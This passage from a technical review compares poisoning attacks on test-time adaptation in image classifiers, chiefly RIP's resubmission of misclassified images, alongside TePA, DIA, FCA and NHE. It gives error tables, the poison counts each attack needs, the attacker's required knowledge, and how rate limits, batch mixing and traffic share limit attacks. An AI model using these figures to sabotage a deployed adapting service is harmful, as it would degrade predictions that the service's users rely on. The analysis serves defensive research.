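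Hoang and colleagues call the result the shifting-boundary effect. The altered copies scatter around the misclassified dog in the network's feature space. The model enlarges the region it labels "cat" to cover them, and that region then takes in more dogs, which gives the attacker more mistakes to collect in the next round. Hoang and colleagues plotted the features of 100 CIFAR-10-C images with five altered copies each, and the copies did spread out in several directions. The plot is a two-dimensional projection that distorts distances, so it only illustrates the effect.

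### Why selection alone stalls

To check the mechanism, Hoang and colleagues reused the two-Gaussian classifier from their study of collapse without an attacker. They set the class means at −1 and 2 with standard deviations of 1, drew 1,000 points, and ran 120 updates. They used random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 in place of augmentation. In the attacked runs, the classifier adapted only to victim-class points that it had just misclassified.

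Only the runs that combined this selection with the noise ended with almost all predictions on one label. With ordinary sampling, the classifier did not collapse. With selection but no noise, the boundary moved, but the classifier did not collapse completely. Slower updates weakened the effect.

A simplified calculation suggests why selection alone stalls. If both variances stay fixed at 1, the boundary lies halfway between the stored means, at 0.5. About 6.7% of the points from the class at 2 fall below it, and they average 0.06. An attacker who submits only those points pulls the other class's stored mean from −1 to 0.06. This moves the boundary to 1.03, where 16.6% of the victim class is misclassified. The misclassified points now average 0.50, so the next shift is smaller. The shifts keep shrinking until the boundary stops at about 1.39, with 27% of the victim class misclassified.

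The noise averages zero, so it doesn't change the mean of the selected points. It adds only 0.04 to the stored variance, which seems too little to cause a collapse. It also pushes some copies across the boundary, where they may get the other label and distort that class too. The simulation doesn't separate these two effects.

### Seven methods on three test sets

The main experiments ran the attack for 500 rounds with batches of 64. The attacker's labelled images had the highest severity of impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values. Hoang and colleagues repeated each attack ten times, each time with a different victim class. They measured each class's error every 25 steps and averaged the results over classes, steps and repetitions.

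They attacked six methods described earlier and RMT (robust mean teacher), which trains a student model to match a teacher model's predictions using symmetric cross-entropy. The table gives the average error in percent.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C, no attack | CIFAR-10-C, RIP | CIFAR-100-C, no attack | CIFAR-100-C, RIP | ImageNet-C, no attack | ImageNet-C, RIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 72.92 | 72.92 | 39.37 | 39.37 | 81.55 | 81.55 |
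| PeTTA | 33.85 | 47.04 | 36.34 | 46.17 | 74.39 | 81.74 |
| RoTTA | 44.92 | 58.72 | 37.51 | 53.54 | 81.05 | 82.37 |
| ROID | 28.36 | 37.19 | 28.85 | 47.29 | 70.61 | 75.36 |
| TRIBE | 45.37 | 55.02 | 36.08 | 56.91 | 77.37 | 79.78 |
| CoTTA | 31.05 | 34.17 | 42.62 | 43.83 | 75.24 | 75.93 |
| RMT | 28.71 | 35.02 | 33.71 | 41.55 | 71.82 | 74.96 |
| EATA | 29.52 | 34.88 | 29.26 | 42.51 | 75.68 | 75.71 |

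The percentages that Hoang and colleagues print beside their results are relative increases in error. The 39% for PeTTA on CIFAR-10-C corresponds to a rise of 13 percentage points, and the 64% for ROID on CIFAR-100-C corresponds to a rise of 18.

Under attack, every method still beat the source model on CIFAR-10-C, but none did on CIFAR-100-C. Much of this contrast comes from the source models. The CIFAR-10 network's error of 72.92% matches its known error on impulse noise, the corruption it handles worst, so adaptation could lose much of its gain and still beat it. The CIFAR-100 network was trained with AugMix, which mixes altered versions of each training image to make a model more robust to corruption. Its error without adaptation was only 39.37%, and a moderate attack was enough to erase the gain from adapting. An operator with a robust source model therefore has less reason to risk adapting.

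On ImageNet-C, the attack made only PeTTA and RoTTA perform worse than the source model, by less than a point each. PeTTA's losses are striking because the three researchers behind the attack also built PeTTA, to prevent collapse. One of its safeguards pulls the model's predictions towards those of the source model. The source model misclassifies nearly three quarters of CIFAR-10 images with impulse noise, so an attacker who collects mistakes will often pick images that both models get wrong. The safeguard would then reinforce the error. Hoang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

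### Errors outside the victim class

RIP targets one class, but most of the added error on the larger test sets was in other classes. PeTTA's average error on CIFAR-10-C rose by 13.2 points. The victim class could account for only about 6.6 of those, since it is one class in ten and its error could rise only from roughly 34% to 100%. On CIFAR-100-C, TRIBE's error rose by 20.8 points, of which the victim class could account for only about 0.6.

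All classes share the network's weights, so updates that blur dogs and cats can also disturb the features that separate ships from trucks. Another possible explanation is the make-up of the attacker's stream. A stream of 500 batches drawn from one class is unusual even if the model classifies every image correctly, and several adaptation methods fail on batches dominated by a few classes. CoTTA's error exceeded 80% on such a stream with no attacker.

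Resubmitting correctly classified images of the same class, as a control, could separate the two causes. The two-Gaussian simulation compared selected with ordinary sampling, but the neural-network experiments compared RIP only with an unattacked stream, so it is unclear how much of the damage depends on the images being misclassified.

### Why CoTTA lost least

CoTTA's error rose by 3.1 points on CIFAR-10-C, 1.2 on CIFAR-100-C and 0.7 on ImageNet-C. Hoang and colleagues were surprised that CoTTA and EATA, the two oldest methods in the comparison, resisted the attack best. They attribute CoTTA's resistance to its use of pseudo-labels from the teacher model, and say that most of its successors take them from the student.

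Other parts of CoTTA probably helped too. In Wang and colleagues' formulas, the student trains on the original image, and the altered copies serve only to average the teacher's predictions. The model therefore does not learn to give the wrong label to each altered copy, which is the step RIP exploits. CoTTA's random restoration may also have limited the damage, and 500 updates may have been too few to move its teacher far.

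The CIFAR-100-C result is weak evidence about CoTTA's resistance to the attack, because CoTTA did worse than the source model there even without it. The experiments may also have tested a reduced version of CoTTA. According to the supplement, adaptation updated only the affine parameters of the batch-normalisation layers, while CoTTA as published updates all trainable weights.

EATA's results are more mixed than "surprisingly resilient" suggests. It lost almost nothing on ImageNet-C and 5.4 points on CIFAR-10-C, but 13.3 points on CIFAR-100-C, more than RMT or PeTTA. Hoang and colleagues attribute its resilience to not training on altered copies of images. But RMT does train on them and lost less on CIFAR-100-C, so augmentation can't be the only factor. EATA's filter against repetitive predictions may also have helped, since it should soon start to discard a long series of similar mistakes.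 The filter's strictness depends on the number of classes, which might explain the uneven results.

### What made the attack stronger or weaker

To isolate the causes, Hoang and colleagues built a plain baseline and changed one part at a time on CIFAR-10-C. The baseline updates a student model's affine parameters using cross-entropy on altered copies of the images, and averages those parameters into a teacher model with a momentum of 0.99.

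The attack's success depended a good deal on the loss. Cross-entropy on altered copies was among the most vulnerable choices, and RMT's loss was less vulnerable. Plain entropy, the loss TENT uses, resisted the attack well, as did the soft likelihood ratio, a modified cross-entropy that needs no altered copies. Entropy minimisation still makes the model more confident in its mistake on the resubmitted picture, but it doesn't train the model to repeat that mistake on variations of that picture.

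This does not make TENT safe, because the test used the entropy loss in a baseline with a slow-moving teacher, which TENT lacks. Other attacks, such as the high-entropy poison of Su and colleagues, severely damaged TENT without relying on augmentation.

The attack did more damage with stronger augmentation. The experiment tested five levels, from rotations of at most 1 degree to rotations of up to 15 degrees with large changes of colour, brightness and scale. Methods typically use the strongest level because it also helps the model adapt to ordinary images.

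The baseline was less vulnerable when its pseudo-labels came from the teacher instead of the student, and when the teacher updated more slowly. Neither change removed the effect. Raising the momentum to 1 would remove it, but the teacher would then never adapt.

The attack produced a similar pattern in the baseline with snow, JPEG compression, motion blur and low contrast as with impulse noise. It also worked with every batch size from 8 to 256. Larger batches favoured the attacker up to about 64 images, after which the advantage levelled off.

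### Three partial defences

Hoang and colleagues also tried three ways of tying the baseline more closely to its source model:

- Source replay mixes labelled training images back into the updates. This supplies correct labels for the victim class, but the operator has to keep the training data, which many services that use TTA can't do.
- A contrastive loss with source prototypes pulls the features of test images towards stored class averages from the training data. It needs only the averages, but a misclassified dog may be pulled towards the average cat.
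- Weight ensembling mixes some of the source weights into the model at each update.

All three helped, but none eliminated the damage. The results for complete methods were similar. ROID already mixes in source weights at every step, but its error still rose by 8.8 points on CIFAR-10-C and 18.4 on CIFAR-100-C.

Hoang and colleagues say that dropping augmentation would remove the risk but lower accuracy on ordinary streams. EATA's loss on CIFAR-100-C casts doubt on whether dropping augmentation would remove the risk.

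Operators could also defend against RIP by using the signals it leaves in the stream, but these experiments did not include such a defence. An operator could limit how often one account may submit near-identical images, or stop the model from learning from the same image twice. The attacker would then have to keep finding new images that the model gets wrong.

### Whether the damage is irrecoverable

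Hoang and colleagues defined model collapse in 2023 as a model no longer predicting a class that still occurs in the stream. When they presented RIP, they added that a collapsed model is "irrecoverable" and that only restoring all the source weights can repair it. They report no experiment in which an attacked model then received clean data, so this claim is untested and the damage could be recoverable or lasting. The error of several methods rose progressively over the rounds, which suggests harm in the weights carried forward rather than in a single batch.

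It is also unclear how many models collapsed. A model that gave every image the same label would have an error of 90% on CIFAR-10-C and 99% on CIFAR-100-C, while the worst average errors under attack were 58.72% and 56.91% respectively. Because these averages cover the whole run, a total failure near its end would not be visible in them. They also might not show the loss of a single class, which is enough for collapse under the definition. Hoang and colleagues show that the plain baseline's predictions on victim-class images moved steadily towards the class it already confused them with most, but this confusion could grow without the victim class disappearing from its predictions.

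The attacker also appears to have been the only source of inputs in the reported experiments. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that RIP has to occupy the stream for a prolonged period. On a shared service, other users' pictures would keep correcting the boundary. The table gives a rough idea of how much this could matter, using the simplified two-Gaussian calculation without augmentation. It shows where the boundary settles when the attacker contributes different shares of the inputs and both classes are equally common among the rest.

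| Attacker's share of the stream | Boundary | Victim-class inputs misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 6.7% |
| 10% | 0.68 | 9.3% |
| 50% | 1.28 | 23% |
| 100% | 1.39 | 27% |

An attacker who supplies half the stream does most of the possible damage, but one who supplies a tenth does little. If the attack then stops and only ordinary inputs arrive, the boundary moves from 1.39 back to 0.90, 0.67 and 0.57 over three full updates, approaching 0.50. The damage is recoverable in this model, but a neural network under augmentation could behave differently. A recovery run on the attacked models would have shown whether it does.

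### Triggering the effect by accident

RIP's poison consists of ordinary images, so users could cause the same harm by accident, as Hoang and colleagues suggest. Someone who gets a wrong answer may upload the same photograph again, and a fixed camera may film one badly lit object for hours while the model mislabels every frame.

The experiments used 32,000 submissions, so a few repeated uploads are unlikely to matter. The camera is a more plausible case because it could supply thousands of similar images without interruption. The workshop paper *Uncovering the Risk of Model Collapsing in Self-Supervised Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (Hoang, Vo and Do, 2024) treats RIP and the slow decline over recurring streams as two forms of the same risk, because in both the model learns from its own unchecked answers, and a RIP attacker raises the share of wrong ones.

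### Other attacks that use only the answers

Few later attacks share RIP's restriction. Nguyen and Nguyen's triggered attack, from May 2026, requires the source model's weights, and the grey-box attacker in *FedPoisonTTP* relies on a distilled surrogate. Nguyen and Nguyen's table of earlier attacks on adapting models omits RIP.

*Research on the robustness of the open-world test-time training model* describes an attack on open-world models that uses only the models' answers. Unlike RIP, the attack changes pixels, but the attacker keeps the changes that leave an image misclassified, so the model probably learns from a series of its own mistakes, as with RIP.

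The damage ranged from almost total to slight. On snowy CIFAR-10 pictures mixed with images of pure noise, accuracy fell from 91% to 3%, but on foggy pictures with the same noise images it fell only from 88% to 80%. On ImageNet-C, accuracy ended at 5% or less in all nine combinations. In one combination on CIFAR-100-C, accuracy rose from 33% to 42%, so the attack appears to have helped.

Accuracy fell unevenly as the number of queries grew. For snowy images, *Research on the robustness of the open-world test-time training model* reports a limited drop over the first 100 queries and a steep one afterwards. For frosty images, the steep drop began only at about 125 queries. A limit on queries could therefore keep an attacker below the threshold, provided the operator knew the threshold for the images in question.

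Earlier adaptation to ordinary images gave some protection. Models that had not yet adapted fell from 61–73% accuracy to 0–23%, and they had more difficulty recovering on clean data than models that had adapted first. These experiments included a clean phase after the attack, which the RIP experiments did not. The results of that phase were mixed, and they come from a model that also has to separate out unknown objects, so they don't show whether CoTTA, PeTTA or the other methods that RIP attacked would recover.

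## Sample counts and attacker knowledge compared

Published papers measure the attacker's effort in different units. Wu and colleagues count poisoned images per batch, Hoang and colleagues count rounds of submissions, and the best-known figure, ten images, comes from a stream with no other users. *FedPoisonTTP* summarizes the early work as showing that a few poisoned samples can substantially degrade an adapting model. On a common scale, that is true for some adaptation methods, but degrading others takes thousands of images.

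### Images, updates and points lost

The table converts batches into images and lists attacks roughly by size. "Poisoned updates" counts the model's updates on data that include poison. For the Lethean attack and TePA's unmixed doses, the accuracy loss is the change from before the poison to after it. For the other rows, it is the difference in accuracy between attacked and unattacked runs. The NHE figures assume a standard stream of 150,000 images and poisoned batches of 200.

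| Attack, target and test images | Poisoned images | Poisoned updates | Share | Pixel change | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TePA on DUA, original CIFAR-100 | 10 | 10 | all of the stream | random noise, typically 29/255 | 34.4 |
| DIA on TENT, ImageNet-C | 20 per batch | every batch | 10% of the batch | any | 29.5 |
| DIA on TENT, CIFAR-10-C | 40 per batch | every batch | 20% of the batch | any | 16.5 |
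| FCA on TENT, CIFAR-10-C | 40 | 1 | 20% of the batch | 8/255 | 18.3 |
| TePA on TTT, glass blur | 50 | 50 | all of the stream | 32/255 | 32.0 |
| Lethean attack on TTT, CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 1,000 | all of the stream | none (quarter turn) | about 80 |
| TePA on TENT, fog | about 1,600 | 40 | 20% of the stream | 32/255 | 4.9 |
| TePA on TENT, fog | 8,000 | 40 | all of the stream | 32/255 | 12.5 |
| NHE on TENT, CIFAR-10-C | 15,000 | 75 | 10% of the stream | 77/255 | 18.5 |
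| RIP on PeTTA, CIFAR-10-C | 32,000 submissions | 500 | all of the stream | none | 13.2 |
| RIP on CoTTA, CIFAR-10-C | 32,000 submissions | 500 | all of the stream | none | 3.1 |
| NHE on TENT, CIFAR-10-C | 75,000 | 375 | half of the stream | 77/255 | 54.1 |
| Strongest of seven attacks on CoTTA, CIFAR-10-C | 75,000 | 375 | half of the stream | 77/255 | 1.9 |

The number of poisoned images alone is a poor predictor of the error. When Su and colleagues poisoned half of the stream, TENT's error on CIFAR-10-C ranged from 18.55%, slightly lower than without an attack, to 73.86%, depending only on how they made the poison. Stronger adversarial examples are not necessarily more effective poison. AutoAttack, a strong suite of algorithms for adversarial examples, raised the error to only 26.29%, while an algorithm that crafts separate noise for each class raised it to 38.80%.

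Adding more poisoned images also has diminishing returns. On a fresh TTT model, 400 poisoned images lowered accuracy on glass blur by only 2 points more than 100 did.

RIP requires less effort from the attacker than its 32,000 submissions suggest, because many are repeats. If every submission showed the victim class, the attacker would need at most 1,000 different images on CIFAR-10-C, 100 on CIFAR-100-C and 50 on ImageNet-C. The service still has to process all 32,000 submissions.

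### Ten images against DUA, thousands against TENT

The poisoned sample counts for DUA and TENT differ because the two methods give a single image very different weight. DUA mixes each image directly into its stored statistics, and the first ten images on a fresh model make up about 55% of those statistics. TENT averages the gradient over a batch of 200, so ten images contribute a twentieth of one small step on the affine parameters. Online TTT takes a full step on its whole feature extractor for every image, so 50 poisoned images were enough.

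DUA gives each new image less weight as it adapts, so the number of poisoned images an attacker needs depends on when the attack starts. Once the momentum reaches its floor of 0.5%, the attacker needs about 160 consecutive images to contribute the same 55% of the statistics, since $0.995^{161}\approx0.447$.

In a busy service, benign images would arrive between the poisoned ones. If a fraction $f$ of a long, well-mixed stream is poisoned, the poison makes up about $f$ of DUA's running statistics, however many images the attacker sends in total. If the noise quadruples the variance of an activation, as before, the stored variance settles near $1+3f$ times its normal value. At $f=10\%$, clean activations shrink to about 88% of their usual size. At 1%, they shrink only to 98.5%, which would probably do little harm.

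TENT's updates accumulate instead of fading at a fixed rate, so counting poisoned batches makes more sense for TENT. But benign batches also move the parameters, so the damage depends on the share of poisoned data too, as the two NHE rows in the table show.

### Fresh models and small test sets

Most of the attacks that needed the fewest poisoned images targeted models that had not yet adapted to any data. Adapting to benign images first protects DUA far more than TTT. After DUA had adapted to 500 benign images, 20 poisoned ones were almost harmless. For TTT, Cong and colleagues found that 200 poisoned images lowered accuracy on glass blur by 37.7 points on a fresh model and by 32.8 points on one that had adapted to 5,000 benign images.

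The ten-image result also makes the attack look stronger because it measures accuracy on original CIFAR-100 images, which the model already classified well without adapting. *FedPoisonTTP* nevertheless describes the evidence as coming from standard corrupted benchmarks. An operator who adapts a model to foggy images would want to know how many poisoned images cancel the gain on those foggy images.

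Small benchmarks also make a modest number of poisoned images look powerful. CIFAR-10-C has 10,000 images for each corruption, so 1,000 poisoned images equal a tenth of the test stream for one corruption. On a service that receives a million uploads a day, they would be a thousandth of the daily uploads.

Models on small test sets also tend to have more accuracy to lose. With half the stream poisoned, NHE lowered TENT's accuracy by 54.1 points on CIFAR-10-C but by 14.5 on ImageNet-C, where TENT started at only 36.5%. The loss was also smaller on ImageNet-C as a proportion of starting accuracy, at 40% against 67%.

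Attacks through the shared batch, by contrast, do more damage on ImageNet-C than on CIFAR-10-C, probably because ImageNet-C's images are larger. DIA reduced TENT's accuracy by 54% on ImageNet-C with a tenth of the batch poisoned, and by 18% on CIFAR-10-C with a fifth poisoned. A CIFAR result can therefore overstate the danger from poisoned updates and understate the danger from poisoned batches.

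### What each attacker has to know

The next table lists what each attack uses in its main form. The column for true labels says whose labels the attacker needs.

| Attack | Current weights | Starting weights | Adaptation method | Data like the training set | True labels | Other users' images | Model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lethean attack | no | no | yes | yes | no | no | no |
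| TePA on DUA | no | no | yes | no | no | no | no |
| TePA on TTT, TENT, RPL | no | no | yes | yes | for training the surrogate | no | no |
| DIA, one victim | yes | not needed | no | no | no | yes | no |
| DIA, indiscriminate | yes | not needed | no | no | benign images in the batch | yes | no |
| FCA | yes | not needed | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| NHE and BLE | no | yes | helps in choosing between them | similar pictures | the attacker's own images | no | class probabilities |
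| RIP | no | no | no | no | the attacker's own images | no | predicted labels |

DIA and FCA work almost as well with the starting weights as with the current ones, so they depend less on current weights than the table suggests. Access to other users' images is harder to get, since a cloud service normally keeps one user's uploads hidden from others. The triggered attack by Nguyen and Nguyen needs only the starting weights and the attacker's own images.

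Researchers disagree about whether outsiders can obtain a model's starting weights. Hoang and colleagues argue that most recent commercial interfaces reveal neither the source model nor its training data, citing OpenAI's interface documentation as an example. Su and colleagues answer, in effect, that many operators start from a public model, such as a ResNet trained on ImageNet or the general-purpose vision model DINOv2. They can both be right about different services. If an operator privately fine-tunes a public model, outsiders can obtain the original weights but not the tuned ones. Neither group tested how well an attack on the public version transfers to the tuned one.

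### Three labels for TePA

Researchers disagree about how much access TePA requires. Hoang and colleagues call it white-box, Su and colleagues grey-box, and Rifat and colleagues black-box. They use the terms differently, and some misdescribe the attack.

The TePA attacker trains a separate surrogate and never sees other users' images, but Hoang and colleagues list TePA as needing the model's parameters, other users' images and the source dataset. They count access to the source model as access to parameters, and write that earlier attackers used the source model as their surrogate.

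Su and colleagues define a grey-box attacker as one who has the architecture and initial weights. TePA's attacker has neither, so TePA is not grey-box by this definition. In their appendix, they correctly state that TePA trains a separate model with a different architecture, but they contradict this by stating that all three protocols they compare, including TePA's, let the attacker obtain the source model. In their survey of earlier work, they use "grey-box" differently, for attackers who have no access to the model and estimate gradients from many queries.

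Black-box is the closest label for TePA, since the attacker has no access to the target model's weights, architecture, gradients or answers. But the attacker does know the adaptation method and, except against DUA, has a labelled dataset resembling the training data. Under the definition used by Hoang's group, a black-box attacker doesn't know the method, so in that respect TePA assumes more than the definition allows. TePA is most accurately described as a transfer attack by someone who knows the method.

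It is unclear how closely the surrogate's data resemble the training data. The paper and its released code conflict, and Cong and colleagues also name CIFAR-10 as the surrogate's dataset when they discuss one attack on a CIFAR-100 model. Whichever dataset they used, it would not give the attacker any view of the model.

Researchers also label the attackers' goals inconsistently. Nguyen and Nguyen describe FCA and the attacks by Su's group as targeting particular classes, although both aim to raise the error on benign images generally.

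### What is enough against each kind of method

The two tables together cover each kind of method. In the last column, the attacker never sees the current or initial weights.

| Kind of method | Fewest poisoned images with a large effect | Without the model's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics recomputed per batch | 5 in a batch of 200 gave one ImageNet-C picture the attacker's label in 81% of trials | FCA and the triggered attack used at least the starting weights |
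| Running statistics (DUA) | 10 to 20 on a fresh model, after which the share of traffic matters | full effect, with plain noise |
| Online TTT | 50 for a loss of 32 points | full effect, and sideways pictures reduced accuracy to guessing |
| Unfiltered self-training (TENT, RPL) | 8,000 in a row for losses of 8 to 15 points on fog and contrast | the same 8,000, made on a surrogate |
| Filtered self-training (EATA, SAR) | 75,000 for losses of 27 and 8 points | RIP cost EATA 5 points on CIFAR-10-C and 13 on CIFAR-100-C |
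| Methods tied to averaged or source weights (CoTTA, ROID) | 75,000 spread evenly cost under 3 points on CIFAR-10-C | RIP cost CoTTA 3 points and ROID 9 on CIFAR-10-C |

An attacker needs little knowledge to damage the methods that are vulnerable to a handful of images. DUA and online TTT update on each image separately without checking it, so the attacker only has to know which method is running. Knowledge matters more when a method filters images. BLE, for example, seriously harmed EATA only when the attacker could track the model's changes.

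CoTTA and ROID look safest, but mainly on the CIFAR datasets. On ImageNet-C, Su and colleagues harmed both with the MaxCE attack, which they computed using only the models' starting weights.

### Conditions on a deployed service

An attacker on a real service usually can't choose which images share a batch. If 1% of uploads are poisoned and the service fills batches of 200 at random, a batch contains two poisoned images on average, and only about one batch in twenty contains five or more. To get FCA's 40 images into a typical batch, the attacker would have to supply a fifth of all traffic or time a burst of uploads to arrive in the same batch. Smaller batches help the attacker only if the service has so little traffic that one person can fill them.

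Operators can also adapt the model separately for each account. TENT changes less than 1% of a model's parameters, so storing a set for each account would take little space. Poisoned images would then harm only the account that sent them, provided that the service also computes batch statistics separately. This would suit a hospital or factory that sends thousands of pictures, but not someone who uploads three.

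Rate limits would stop some attacks and barely affect others. With a limit of 1,000 uploads per account per day, one account would need eight days to upload the 8,000 images of TePA's attack on TENT and 75 days to upload the 75,000 images of the strongest NHE attack. An attacker with a hundred accounts could do either in less than a day. Limits don't hinder the optimisation, because Su and colleagues run it on the surrogate and send each finished image once. The attacker doesn't need much computing time either, since NHE still raised TENT's error to 67% with 10 optimisation steps per batch instead of 40.

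On a large service, the share of traffic is a bigger obstacle for the attacker than the limit on one account. The 15,000 poisoned images that made up a tenth of the test stream would be only 1.5% of the traffic on a service that receives a million uploads a day. To keep a 10% share, the attacker would have to send 100,000 images a day for as long as the attack lasts. Neither Su's group nor Cong and colleagues report results for continuous streams with a poisoned share between 0 and 10%, so it is unclear how much damage TENT would suffer at 1%. Hoang and colleagues concede that their attack, like earlier ones, has to occupy the stream for a long time, and Rifat and colleagues say that TePA is no longer a threat if the attacker can reach the stream only intermittently.

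Hoang's group also argues that a trained detector could reject images with added noise, which would leave RIP as the practical attack. They cite work on such detectors but did not test one on any test-time poison. Detection may be harder here than for ordinary adversarial examples, because services adapt to handle the noisy and blurred pictures their users send, and a strict detector would reject many of those.

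There is little published evidence that anyone has met these conditions in practice. Cong and colleagues write that TTA already serves security-sensitive fields such as autonomous driving and medical diagnosis, and that TTT is widely used in the real world. They cite research papers for this, on topics such as segmenting medical images and tracking objects in video, and none of their examples is a running service that learns from the public's uploads. Cong's, Su's and Hoang's groups all report results only on standard test sets, and none describes an attack on a deployed system.

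This does not rule out an incident, since none of these groups searched for one and companies have little reason to report such attacks. An operator might also fail to recognise an attack, because a drop in accuracy would first appear as user complaints, and a triggered attack might cause too few to be noticed.
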